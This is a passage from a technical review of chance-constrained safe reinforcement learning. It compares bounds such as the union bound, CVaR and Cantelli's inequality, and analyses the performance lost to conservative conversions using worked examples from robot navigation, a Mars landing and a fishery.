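The gap between the bounds widens as the allowed risk δ shrinks. For δ = 0.1%, the exact Gaussian margin is 3.09 standard deviations, compared with 3.37 for CVaR, 3.72 for Chernoff and 31.6 for Cantelli. With d = 10 and σ = 1, Cantelli's inequality would require a mean of −21.6, which is impossible for a cost that cannot be negative.

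Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the exponential bound on a problem in which an investor divides one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets to maximise the profit that the portfolio reaches with probability 95%. The returns were sums of log-normal variables, for which the exponential average is infinite. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore rounded the returns down to a finite set of values, which made the average finite and kept the conversion conservative.

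The resulting portfolio had a guaranteed profit of 0.0586 and missed it in about 0.2% of simulations, although the investor would have accepted 5%. Nemirovski and Shapiro then raised the risk level in the formula until the simulated risk came close to the 5% limit. With 30% in the formula, the guaranteed profit rose to 0.0689, and the portfolio missed it in 4.3% of 10,000 simulations. A separate simulation showed with 99.9% confidence that the true optimum was at most 0.0799. The original conversion lost between 15% and 27% of the attainable profit, and tuning recovered at least about half of that loss. However, tuning replaces a proof with a statistical test, and Nemirovski and Shapiro recommend it only when the allowed risk is large enough to measure by simulation.

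### Why CVaR does not help with the number of unsafe steps

It would be natural to expect CVaR to improve on the union bound for joint constraints, but it gains nothing if the cost is the number of unsafe steps, N. If at most a fraction δ of runs contain a violation, the worst fraction δ includes all of them. The other runs in that fraction contribute zero, so

CVaR(N) = E[N]/δ.

Requiring this to be at most 1 gives E[N] ≤ δ again, so in the earlier choice between a short and a long route with δ = 5%, the CVaR limit allows the short route in only 6.25% of runs.

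The condition on the violation probability is necessary because a robot with exactly one unsafe step in every run has a CVaR of 1 but always violates the joint constraint. A strict limit, CVaR(N) < 1, excludes this case.

CVaR can do better with a cost that measures how deep a violation is instead of how long it lasts. Let g(s) be positive outside the safe set and negative or zero inside it, for example the distance by which a robot has crossed a wall. The trajectory is safe if the largest value of g along it is at most zero. Requiring the CVaR of this maximum to be at most zero therefore guarantees the joint constraint, and a violation that lasts ten steps counts only once. Geng and Xie point out that taking the maximum turns any joint constraint into a single one but can destroy structure that made the original conditions easy to handle.

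The Stanford slides apply this method to a problem with five decision variables, ten random linear conditions and an allowed risk of 10%. The CVaR solution had a risk of about 4% in 10,000 new samples, less than half the allowed level. The slides do not give the true optimum, so the performance loss is unknown.

The result depends on how each condition's g is scaled. Doubling one condition's g does not change whether the robot violates it, but it can change the CVaR of the maximum. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints*, report a 2013 result that applies when a designer knows only means and variances and guards against every distribution consistent with them. With the best scaling factors, the worst-case CVaR constraint is then exactly equivalent to the worst-case chance constraint, but finding those factors is a non-convex problem.

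### Learning with a CVaR limit

A learning algorithm has to estimate these quantities from sampled runs, so a bound that is conservative in theory may not be in training. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives an early method for constrained MDPs that adjusts the auxiliary variable ν, the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ together. The algorithm raises ν when more than a fraction δ of the sampled runs cost more than ν, and lowers it when fewer do. Each run that costs more than ν also shifts the policy away from the actions taken in that run, with a weight proportional to (C − ν)/δ. The algorithm raises λ while the estimated CVaR is above d and lowers it while the estimate is below d.

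The three updates run at different speeds, with ν fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy, but the guarantee applies only to the limit, not to the policies used during training. They also give a version for the chance constraint itself, which replaces max(C − ν, 0) with an indicator of whether the run reached d. This removes the conservatism of CVaR, but the constraint term no longer reflects the size of an overrun.

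A poor choice of ν can only make the CVaR constraint stricter, because ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/δ is at least as large as the true CVaR for every ν. Errors in estimating the expectation, however, can make the limit unsafe. With δ = 5%, only about one run in 20 contributes to the estimate, and dividing by δ multiplies any error by 20. If the algorithm also chooses ν to minimise the estimate on the same runs, the estimated CVaR is too low on average.

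In a purchasing problem with a CVaR limit of 3, the policy that Chow and colleagues learned had a CVaR of only 2. They attribute this to local optimality and suggest mixing the learned policy with the unconstrained one until the CVaR reaches the limit. Some mixture will reach it, because CVaR changes continuously with the mixing weight. But the designer has to compute the CVaR of each mixture, because it can be higher than the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, as with the two policies above.

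### Learning the quantile directly

*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) avoids conservative bounds. It requires the (1 − δ)-quantile q of the cost (the value at risk) to be at most d. After each batch of samples, the algorithm moves its estimate of q part of the way towards that batch's quantile.

The exact gradient of the quantile is

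∇q = −∇P(C ≤ q) / f(q),

where f is the probability density of the cost. Since the density is hard to estimate, Li and colleagues leave it out. This changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and λ can make up the difference at the optimum. Their printed formulas also contain a sign error, which makes λ penalise runs below the quantile. To lower the quantile, the penalty has to fall on the runs above it.

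The word "tilted" in the title refers to the update of λ. Early in training, q may be several times d, so λ rises quickly. Once the policy is safe, λ falls slowly because q cannot go below zero, and the policy can remain too cautious for a long time. The algorithm therefore uses a small step for early increases and a larger one for later decreases.

Without a conservative margin, errors in q affect safety directly. For a batch of 100 independent runs, a Gaussian cost with σ = 1, and δ = 5%, the standard error of the estimated quantile is about 0.21. If the estimate is too low by that amount, a policy that appears to meet the limit exactly has a true risk of about 7.6%. Smoothing over batches reduces this noise, but the estimate then lags when the policy becomes riskier.

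Li and colleagues define the quantile over the cost remaining from each sampled state, not only over the total cost from the start of a run. Suppose every run costs 10.4, spread evenly over 100 steps, with no discounting. Every run exceeds a limit of 10, but 95% of the remaining costs are below about 9.9, so the estimated quantile passes the test. Their method discounts costs, which weakens this effect in long runs.

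Their convergence proof does not remove these difficulties. It assumes that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which is unrealistic for a neural network, and it replaces the training loss with the Lagrangian.

### Learning from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality in the form

(1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

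Since σ² = E[C²] − μ², their algorithm has to estimate the average of C² as well as the mean. Let yₜ be the cost accumulated before step t, and cₜ the cost at that step. Without discounting,

C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

Adding yₜ to the state therefore turns C² into a sum of step costs, which a standard algorithm for constrained MDPs can estimate.

The squared condition works only when μ is below d. With μ = 20, d = 10 and σ = 1, the left side is 19 and the right side is 100, so the condition holds even though almost every run exceeds the limit. Therefore, when the estimated mean is at or above d, the algorithm switches to the ordinary limit E[C] ≤ d until the mean has fallen far enough.

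One of their test environments, a frozen lake, shows why it helps to include the variance. A tile of deep snow always costs 2, while a tile of ice costs 0.5 plus another 10 with probability 10%. The total should stay below 15 with probability 95%. Six tiles of ice have a mean cost of 9, compared with 12 for six tiles of snow, but the total on ice exceeds 15 in about 11% of runs. Under Cantelli's inequality, the ice fails and the snow, whose cost does not vary, passes. Markov's inequality would limit the mean to 0.75, which rules out both.

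Tangri and Calliess argue that an algorithm can learn the mean and variance from safe runs alone. This is plausible for a battery that drains a little at every step, because ordinary runs show how much consumption varies, but less plausible when failures have a separate cause. Suppose δ = 1% and a fault pushes the cost over the limit in 2% of runs. A batch of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no fault, in which case its mean and variance describe only ordinary runs.

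Smaller errors in estimating σ matter less. In the example with d = 10, σ = 1 and δ = 5%, underestimating σ by 10% raises the permitted mean from 5.64 to 6.08. Cantelli's inequality then guarantees a risk of at most 6.1% instead of 5%. If the cost is nearly Gaussian, the true risk is still far below 5%, so the bound's conservatism also protects against moderate estimation error.

Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far a single policy update can violate the Cantelli condition, but it is probably too loose to be useful in practice. One of its factors is about 1,400 when the cost's discount factor is 0.99 and the limit on the size of each update is 0.01, and part of the expression is multiplied by 2/δ. The proof assumes exact values for the mean, the second moment and the effect of changing actions, whereas the algorithm estimates all three from samples. With a discount factor below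 1, the Cantelli condition also gives late costs too little weight.

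## Proven bounds on the performance lost

Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the performance loss V* − V̂ for the basic conversion E[N] ≤ δ, in its averaged form:

E[safe fraction] ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1).

Let λ be the optimal Lagrange multiplier of this converted problem. Their first theorem is

0 ≤ V* − V̂ ≤ λδ · T/(T + 1).

Here λ is the price of the safe fraction, the rate at which the best reward rises as the required fraction falls. One more unsafe step lowers the safe fraction by 1/(T + 1), so the price of one unsafe step is λ_N = λ/(T + 1), and the upper limit becomes

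V* − V̂ ≤ λ_N · Tδ.

The second form shows more clearly how the bound depends on the horizon. If the penalty for each unsafe step is fixed, λ grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the bound. In the first form, T appears to have little effect, and Chen and colleagues note that the bound is about λδ for long runs.

### The proof

Every trajectory satisfies

1{N ≥ 1} ≤ N ≤ (T + 1) · 1{N ≥ 1},

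because a failed run has at least one unsafe step and at most T + 1. The left inequality makes the conversion conservative. By the right one, a policy with a trajectory risk of at most δ has an expected number of unsafe steps of at most (T + 1)δ. The policies that meet the chance constraint therefore include all those with E[N] ≤ δ and lie among those with E[N] ≤ (T + 1)δ. If v(b) is the best value attainable with E[N] ≤ b, then V̂ = v(δ) and

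v(δ) ≤ V* ≤ v((T + 1)δ).

It remains to limit how much v can rise between these two points. A mixed policy that draws between the best policies for two limits averages both their expected numbers of unsafe steps and their expected rewards, so v is concave and its graph never rises above a tangent. The slope of the tangent at δ is λ_N, which gives

v(b) ≤ v(δ) + λ_N(b − δ).

Setting b = (T + 1)δ completes the proof.

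In the earlier choice between a short and a long route, v(b) = 12.5b until b reaches 0.8, where the robot takes the short route every time. The gain per unsafe step is therefore 12.5. The run has ten states, so T = 9, and with δ = 0.05 the bound on the loss is 12.5 × 9 × 0.05, or about 5.6. The actual loss is 1.875.

If each run had 100 states and the short route still led to four unsafe steps in 20% of runs, the loss would stay the same but the bound would rise to 61.9, even though no policy earns more than 10. A designer can avoid this by solving the constrained MDP twice, with limits of δ and (T + 1)δ, and using v((T + 1)δ) − v(δ) as the bound, which is 9.375 for 100 states. This bound is never larger than the one from the multiplier, and computing it requires only ordinary constrained-MDP software.

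### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues assume that the policy class can represent every policy that chooses its action from the current state, because their proof relies on the converted problem having no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is no gap for discounted problems. The discounted visit frequencies of all such policies form a convex set, so the average of two policies' frequencies is exactly the frequencies of some third policy that randomises at each step. This makes v concave without having to pick one of the two policies at random at the start.

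The proof covers runs of infinite length. In an undiscounted run of fixed length, a policy that ignores the step number can't always reproduce the average of two others, so the designer should include the step number in the state.

A neural network can only approximate the full class. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within a total difference of ε in every state, the error in the dual value is at most

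(B₀ + λ′B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the safety signal at each step, and λ′ is the multiplier of a slightly stricter problem. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and signals no larger than 1, the error is at most 1 + λ′, while the total discounted reward can be as high as 100. Chen and colleagues say that their theorem holds for such networks with an added error, which a larger network can make arbitrarily small. However, Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks used in practice output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A network of this kind can't put half of its probability on passing a pillar to the left and half on passing to the right, however large it is.

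They also measured the duality gap in a small grid world with a safe bridge and a shorter, unsafe one. The gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, and shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step instead. Grouping neighbouring cells, so that the policy had to treat them alike, made the gap larger, and with the coarsest grouping the robot did not learn to reach the goal.

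When there is a duality gap, we have to add it to the upper bound. Suppose the robot with two routes may not randomise and δ = 0.2. The short route meets the chance constraint, so V* = 10, but its expected 0.8 unsafe steps violate the expectation constraint, so V̂ = 0. The best multiplier is again 12.5 and gives a dual value of 2.5, so the duality gap is 2.5. The theorem's bound of 22.5 is loose enough that it still exceeds the loss of 10. A tighter bound can fail here, as the next derivation shows.

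The theorem also requires the converted problem to have a solution, preferably with some room to spare. Suppose a known policy has value V_s and an expected number of unsafe steps n_s strictly below δ. This requirement is called Slater's condition. If there is no duality gap, then

λ_N ≤ (V̂ − V_s)/(δ − n_s).

The performance loss is therefore finite, but it can become very large as n_s approaches δ. If no policy meets the converted limit, the multiplier is infinite and the theorem does not bound the loss.

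### A sharper bound from the mean violation length

The theorem allows for every failed run being unsafe throughout. Using the actual length of violations gives a much tighter bound. Chen and colleagues do not state this tighter bound, but the derivation here changes only one step of their proof.

Let m be the mean violation length of the policy that is optimal under the chance constraint. Its trajectory risk is at most δ, so its expected number of unsafe steps is at most mδ. Therefore V* ≤ v(mδ), and the tangent inequality gives

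V* − V̂ ≤ λ_N · (m − 1)δ.

For the two routes, m = 4 and the bound is 12.5 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.875, which equals the actual loss. If m = 1, the bound is zero, as it should be. Without randomisation, where δ = 0.2, the formula gives only 7.5, and the duality gap of 2.5 must be added to reach the actual loss of 10.

There is also a version without a multiplier. Let V₀ be the best value among policies with no risk at all, if such policies exist. Suppose the designer draws the chance-optimal policy with probability 1/m and the best zero-risk policy otherwise. The mixture has at most δ expected unsafe steps, so it meets the conversion, and

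V̂ ≥ V₀ + (V* − V₀)/m.

The conversion therefore keeps at least 1/m of the reward the robot can gain by taking risk. For the two routes, it keeps exactly a quarter.

Both formulas use the value of m under the optimal policy, which the designer doesn't know. The designer can instead use an upper limit on m that holds for every policy. For example, if a robot can be unsafe for at most four steps in any run, m can't exceed 4.

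A lower bound on the loss requires a lower limit on the violation length. Write V*(x) for the best value when the allowed risk is x, and suppose that the mean violation length is between m_min and m_max under every policy that takes any risk. A policy that meets E[N] ≤ δ then has a trajectory risk of at most δ/m_min. Conversely, every policy with a risk of at most δ/m_max meets the conversion. It follows that

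V*(δ) − V*(δ/m_min) ≤ V* − V̂ ≤ V*(δ) − V*(δ/m_max).

When the two lengths are equal, these inequalities give the loss exactly. They hold for any policy class and don't require concavity or a multiplier. But computing V*(x) means solving the chance-constrained problem itself, so they are more useful for theory than for design. With m_max = T + 1, the upper bound requires no knowledge of the violations.

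| Upper bound on the loss for the two routes, δ = 0.05 | 10 states | 100 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem of Chen and colleagues, λ_N · Tδ | 5.6 | 61.9 |
| Solving the converted problem twice, v((T + 1)δ) − v(δ) | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Comparing two risk levels, V*(δ) − V*(δ/(T + 1)) | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| Using the violation length, λ_N · (m − 1)δ | 1.875 | 1.875 |

### Does the loss disappear for small risks?

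Since the theorem's bound contains the factor δ, Chen and colleagues suggest that the two problems become equivalent as δ approaches zero, but they note that the multiplier also depends on δ. At δ = 0 the problems are equivalent because both forbid every violation.

For a fixed horizon, the absolute loss vanishes as δ goes to zero if zero risk is attainable. The value under the conversion lies between V*(δ/(T + 1)) and V*(δ). As δ falls, V*(δ) never increases and never drops below V₀, so both bounds approach the same finite limit. If V* is continuous at zero, that limit is V₀.

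This result is weaker than it may seem, because the reward that the robot gains by taking risk usually vanishes too. In the example with two routes, the chance constraint allows a value of 50δ and the conversion allows 12.5δ, for every δ up to 0.2. At δ = 0.001, the loss is 0.0375, but the robot could gain at most 0.05 by taking risk. The conversion gives up 75% of that gain at every one of these risk levels, so the two problems don't become equivalent in the sense that matters to a designer who has decided to accept some risk.

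The loss can also shrink as δ falls when zero risk is unattainable. Suppose a robot has to stay behind a single wall and can always lower its risk by moving farther away, but loses one unit of reward for each standard deviation of distance it keeps from the wall. Suppose also that it is unsafe for four steps whenever it fails. If the trajectory risk follows the Gaussian formula for one wall, the reward lost to the conversion equals the extra distance, in standard deviations, needed to cut the risk from δ to δ/4. This is about 0.60 at δ = 5% and about 0.27 at δ = 0.0001%.

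In a bounded room with Gaussian noise, the lowest attainable risk, R_min, is above zero. As the designer tightens the risk limit δ towards R_min, the converted problem may become infeasible while the original still has feasible policies. Tightening the limit then increases the performance lost to the conversion.

### When only the conversion is infeasible

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a robot into a hazard in 2% of runs, whatever the robot does, and getting out takes at least four steps. The expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is then at least 0.08. With δ = 5%, the robot can meet the chance constraint, but no policy meets E[N] ≤ 0.05. The same is true for every δ from 2% to just below 8%.

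An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier automatically raises the penalty for an unsafe step in proportion to E[N] − δ. This difference is at least 0.03 here, so the penalty grows without limit. The designer can see that the policy never satisfies the expectation constraint, but can't tell from this whether the original chance constraint is also impossible to satisfy.

Paternain and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the conversion to have a solution, which is that some policy has a trajectory risk of at most δ/(T + 1). Such a policy has at most δ expected unsafe steps. For a run of ten states and δ = 5%, the risk limit is 0.5%. They state that a solution is not guaranteed without such a policy, and that a practical algorithm needs a slightly safer one. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because a policy with a single unsafe step in 4% of runs and none in the rest has eight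 times that risk but still meets E[N] ≤ 0.05.

Even when the conversion has a solution, no bound on the loss can depend on δ and T alone. Suppose the short route earns nothing and leads to four unsafe steps in 5% of runs, while the safe route earns −K. With δ = 5%, the chance constraint allows the short route every time, so V* = 0. The conversion allows it in only a quarter of runs, so V̂ = −0.75K. The loss is therefore 0.75K, which grows without limit as K increases. Any general bound has to include some measure of how much reward is given up for safety, and the theorem uses the multiplier.

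### The duality gap of the chance constraint

One can also put a multiplier on the chance constraint itself. Let D* be the dual value for the best such multiplier. Chen and colleagues prove as a corollary that

0 ≤ D* − V* ≤ λδ · T/(T + 1),

where λ is still the multiplier of the converted problem. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a completely safe run never exceeds the expected safe fraction. For any price, replacing the probability with the fraction can therefore only raise the value of the Lagrangian, the sum of the reward and the priced constraint. This gives D* ≤ v((T + 1)δ), the same upper limit as for V*.

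The gap can be positive because their policies depend only on the current state. Suppose a robot passes two forks in succession. At each fork, a fast lane earns 5 but has a 10% chance of causing one unsafe step, and a safe lane earns nothing. The allowed trajectory risk is 9.5%. If the robot must randomise separately at each fork, the best policy takes the fast lane with probability about 49% at each one and earns about 4.87 on average.

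If the robot tosses a coin once to choose between taking both fast lanes and taking both safe ones, its risk is exactly 9.5% and it earns 5. The two risks then fall in the same runs, and a run that fails twice counts only once. The dual value D* is also 5, so the duality gap for the original policies is about 0.13. Adding the violation flag raises the best value to about 5.23, because after a violation at the first fork the robot can take the second fast lane without adding to its trajectory risk.

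There is no gap with both the flag and the initial draw, as in the exact solution of Schmid and colleagues. The corollary's bound is again very loose. If each fork and each lane counts as a state, T is 3 and the penalty for an unsafe step is 50, so the bound is 14.25, which is more than the highest possible reward of 10.

### Tighter bounds on the risk itself

All these losses begin with the union bound, so a tighter bound on the trajectory risk admits more policies and can reduce the loss. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) compares several such bounds for a robot that follows a planned path under Gaussian noise. The robot's dynamics and feedback controller are linear, so its positions at all steps are jointly Gaussian. One can then compute pₜ, the probability of being unsafe at step t, and pₛₜ, the probability of being unsafe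 at both s and t.

The simplest of their improved upper bounds subtracts the overlap between neighbouring steps:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Σ pₜ − Σ pₜ₋₁,ₜ.

The right side is the expected number of separate excursions into the unsafe set, because within each run that number equals the number of unsafe steps minus the number of neighbouring unsafe pairs. A hazard visit that lasts four consecutive steps therefore counts once. Hunter's bound improves on this by choosing which pairs to subtract. It treats the steps as points in a network and finds the loop-free set of links with the largest total overlap. Kwerel's bound uses only the sum of all the pair probabilities.

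Lower bounds on the true risk show how much of a calculated risk may come from the method of calculation. Fréchet's bound is the largest single pₜ. Dawson and Sankoff's bound uses the sum of the pₜ and the sum of the pair probabilities, and is the best possible from these two sums alone.

Patil and Tanaka tested the bounds on 100 planned paths in random environments, using 100,000 simulated runs of each path as the reference. The middle column below applies the same formulas to the short route, assuming that its violations always fall on the same four consecutive steps:

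| Bound | Short route (true risk 20%) | Mean error over 100 paths, in percentage points | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union bound (upper) | 80% | 40.6 | 0.01 s |
| Kwerel (upper) | 56% | 38.2 | 2.43 s |
| Neighbouring steps (upper) | 20% | 10.3 | 0.18 s |
| Hunter (upper) | 20% | 8.6 | 2.41 s |
| Fréchet (lower) | 20% | 40.1 | 0.01 s |
| Dawson and Sankoff (lower) | 20% | 16.7 | 2.44 s |

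Simulation took about 47 seconds per path. The errors were large partly because the paths were dangerous, since the planner had only ensured that the planned positions were free of obstacles. An error of 40 percentage points would be less typical at an allowed risk of 1%. Patil and Tanaka also did not plan new paths with these bounds, so their results measure errors in the estimated risk, not the performance lost.

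They do point out that the neighbouring-step bound is a sum over time, like the union bound, so a planner could use it directly. In a constrained MDP, the constraint would count 1 for each move from a safe state to an unsafe one, plus 1 if the run starts unsafe. This requires no violation flag, and the earlier loss formula applies with the mean number of excursions per failed run in place of m. For the short route this number is 1, so the loss disappears. If a robot keeps crossing the edge of a hazard, every entry still counts, although the robot has failed only once.

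Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized constraint for probabilistic safe reinforcement learning*, also propose an intermediate formulation, which has both the joint chance constraint and the cumulative constraint as special cases. They argue that the cumulative constraint gives less noisy gradient estimates but worse solutions. A conversion with a higher theoretical loss may therefore still be easier to train with.

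Finer time steps widen the differences between the bounds. When Patil and Tanaka sampled the same continuous motion more often, the union bound quickly rose to 100%. They warn that a planner using it may choose needlessly cautious paths or find none when a feasible one exists. The neighbouring-step bound also became looser, but much more slowly. One likely reason is that a noisy path can cross a boundary several times in quick succession, and frequent sampling counts more of these crossings as separate excursions. Dawson and Sankoff's lower bound became tighter, and it remains valid for the continuous motion because that motion includes every sampled collision. The upper bounds are not guaranteed to hold for the continuous motion, since the robot can hit an obstacle between samples.

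## The loss on problems solved exactly

On a small grid, dynamic programming can find optimal policies for both the original problem and its conversion, so the difference between the policies' costs is the performance loss, with no error from training. It also gives each policy's risk on the grid without simulation.

A learning algorithm adds its own error, which can be as large as the loss itself. In their 2026 paper on delivery robots, Schmid and colleagues solved the same problem with dynamic programming and with reinforcement learning in four environments. The cost of successful deliveries was 14%, 14% and 32% higher under the learned policy in three environments, and 6% lower in the fourth. The learned policy can have a lower cost because dynamic programming is optimal only for the grid and the two policies' success rates were only approximately equal.

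### Planning a landing on Mars

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014; journal version 2015) developed the per-step penalty method that later became the standard of comparison in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. They wanted spacecraft to manage risk on board. For the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, ground operators had decided whether to correct the course before atmospheric entry by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% and 96% respectively.

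The method limits E[N] to δ and searches for the right penalty λ on each unsafe step, usually in 10 to 30 rounds. It returns a single deterministic policy, so it can also lose performance by excluding mixed policies.

Ono and colleagues first tested it on a robot that crosses a 100 × 100 grid with five rectangular obstacles in 50 steps. Dividing their values of E[N] by the failure rates in 10,000 simulations gives the mean violation length m:

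| Allowed risk δ | E[N] | Simulated failure rate | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0870 | 8.05% | 1.08 |
| 1% | 0.0095 | 0.81% | 1.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.06% | 1.5 |

The m in the last row is very uncertain because it is based on about six failures. In the other two rows, failed runs rarely had more than one unsafe step, probably because the robot can move up to five cells at a time and the penalty makes it leave an obstacle at once. Ono and colleagues conclude that the method is only moderately conservative. At δ = 10%, two thirds of the unused risk came from the gap between δ and E[N] rather than from the union bound. They attribute this gap to the problem's non-convexity and the tolerance of the search for λ.

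These figures measure unused risk, but the path lengths suggest that little performance was lost. Over 100 random maps, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the planned path by only 5.6% on average. At δ = 1%, an m of 1.17 cuts the allowed risk by about 15%, which should lengthen the path far less.

The Mars landing problem has four million states, one for each square metre of a real 2 km by 2 km site. The lander corrects its course in three stages, and the cost is the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a given number of science targets. The expected distance was 637.8 m for δ = 1%, 644.8 m for δ = 0.1% and 645.5 m for δ = 0.01%, so cutting the risk a hundredfold added only 1.2%. In a similar lunar problem, allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 had a larger effect. It let the spacecraft descend more steeply and land more precisely, which shortened the drive by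 4.1%.

With δ = 0.1%, the Mars lander used less than a sixth of its allowed risk. As λ rises, the best landing point jumps from one science target to another with fewer hazards nearby, which lowers the risk from above 0.1% to 0.016%. Yet the error bound of Ono and colleagues implies that even a mixed policy for the converted problem could shorten the drive by at most 0.67 m, or 0.1%.

The landing problem is an easy case for the union bound. A lander touches down once, and the hazards seem to matter only at that moment. If so, N cannot exceed 1 and the conversion loses nothing. Ono and colleagues compared their method with a brute-force search over all four million landing points, and their method found the exact optimum in 24 of 100 trials. But they used a single-stage version, where the union bound has only one term, so the comparison tests the search for λ and not the conversion.

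Low risk levels also reduce the loss when the noise has light tails. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that, for problems with a single decision instead of a policy, the conservatism of the union bound vanishes as δ approaches zero if the uncertainty is light-tailed. For example, cutting the risk to a quarter for the earlier robot beside a wall takes less and less extra margin as δ falls. If the probability of a large disturbance were inversely proportional to the square of its size, the same cut would double the margin at every risk level.

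### When the cheapest positions are unsafe

Schmid and colleagues' 2023 experiments include longer violations and much higher risks. In the room with hazards, where both policies were safe with probability 0.9, the average cost over 150 simulated runs was 7,260 for the exact policy and 7,580 for the per-step policy, or 4.4% more. Schmid and colleagues give no standard error, and 150 runs are few for a difference of this size.

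They then moved the unsafe area to the middle of the room, so that the cheapest positions were unsafe, and started the robot at (19, 19). The percentages below show the extra cost relative to the exact solution:

| Required safety | Exact solution | Per-step penalty, true safety | Per-step penalty, safety from the union bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 4,122 | Not given | 5,822 (+41%) |
| 0.1 | 1,522 | 3,330 (+119%) | 4,113 (+170%) |

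At a required safety of 0.1, the loss has two sources. Replacing the one-time penalty with a per-step penalty adds 1,808 to the cost, even when the designer measures the true safety. Using the union bound to measure safety adds another 783. About 70% of the loss therefore comes from the per-step penalty's wrong ranking, and a designer who relaxed the limit until the true safety fell to 0.1 would recover only the other 30%.

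The ranking matters so much here because up to 90% of runs may fail. In those runs, the exact policy can take the robot to the centre and keep it there at almost no cost, while the per-step policy incurs a penalty for every step the robot spends there. The exact method achieves a safety of 0.6 at a cost of about 4,100, while the union bound guarantees only 0.1 at nearly the same cost.

Few designers would accept a 40% risk of failure, let alone 90%. In Schmid and colleagues' plot, the cost curves get closer as the required safety rises but do not meet, because the ranking error can remain even when λ is very large.

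### A fishery with no feasible conversion

In the fishery problem, violations are almost permanent. In each of 100 steps, about 20% of the fish die naturally, a highly variable number of young fish join the stock, and the fishers choose their fishing effort. Schmid and colleagues set the critical stock at 13 units and solved the problem on a grid of 60 stock sizes and six levels of effort.

The union bound turns the required safety of 0.75 into E[N] ≤ 0.25. If collapses happened halfway through the period on average, m would be about 50, and the risk of collapse would have to stay below 0.5% instead of 25%. Schmid and colleagues report that the converted problem has no solution.

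To compare the methods anyway, they adjusted the per-step penalty until the true safety was 0.75. The expected catch was then 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the exact policy, a loss of 6.5%. This figure includes only the loss from the wrong ranking. A designer who relied on the union bound itself would have no policy and might wrongly conclude that the stock could not support any fishing at the required safety.

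### Where the savings come from

Part of the exact policy's advantage comes from its behaviour in failed runs. In the room, about a tenth of the runs fail under either policy. If the whole average cost reduction of 320 came from those runs, the cost of each would be about 3,200 lower. That is possible for a robot that fails early, because each step at the starting distance adds 338 to the cost and a step at the centre adds nothing.

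The exact policy can also fail on purpose. Suppose that a robot has not yet violated the constraint and would finish safely with probability p if it kept trying, and that giving up would save an expected cost K but make failure certain. Giving up is better when

K > λp.

In the room, λ is 12,645. With p = 0.9, giving up would have to save about 11,400, more than the total cost of an average run. With p = 0.1, it would have to save only about 1,300, roughly the cost of four steps at the starting distance. The robot therefore gives up mainly when it would probably fail anyway.

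For the delivery robot, which has 15 steps to reach its target, giving up pays from the start. The table gives its average costs in four environments under the standard objective and under the one that disregards failed runs:

| Environment | Successful runs, standard objective | Successful runs, failed runs disregarded | Failed runs, standard objective | Failed runs, failed runs disregarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
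| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs have a cost below 1 because most of them end near the starting point. In the environment with a slit, the average cost was 9.46 over all runs and 11.39 over successful runs. The standard policy's cost therefore appears 17% lower, although the cost of each successful delivery is 13% higher. Allowing more risk did not lower the cost of its successful deliveries and only increased the share of runs in which the robot stayed where it was.

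If V* comes from the standard objective, part of the measured performance loss may be money saved by not delivering parcels. The union bound would not prevent this either, because a robot that never leaves its starting point misses the target only at the last step and so incurs a single penalty under both methods.

Schmid and colleagues warn that the exact policy may be controversial, partly because it can involve deliberate failure. Deliberate failure can be optimal because the original problem measures safety and cost only on average over infinitely many runs.

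Whether the recovered performance is worth having depends on whether harm continues after the first violation. If a batch of vaccine is ruined once it gets too warm, further cooling wastes energy, and the exact policy is right to stop. If the forbidden part of the room contains people, every further step there puts them at risk, and the saving comes from taking those steps. The designer can then include that harm in the ordinary cost, which the policy still minimises after a violation.

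### Few problems and coarse grids

Schmid and colleagues, who developed the exact method, measured the losses on only three problems, all of their own choosing: two versions of the room problem and the fishery. Problems favour their method when unsafe positions do well on the objective or when violations are permanent. Ono and colleagues tested the conversion on problems with short violations and allowed risks of 10% or less, both of which favour the union bound. Their finding that the conversion is moderately conservative is therefore compatible with the large losses that Schmid and colleagues found.

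No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also converts the chance constraint exactly into an additive one, by adding a flag that equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. This supports the exact formulation but does not show how much the union bound reduces performance.

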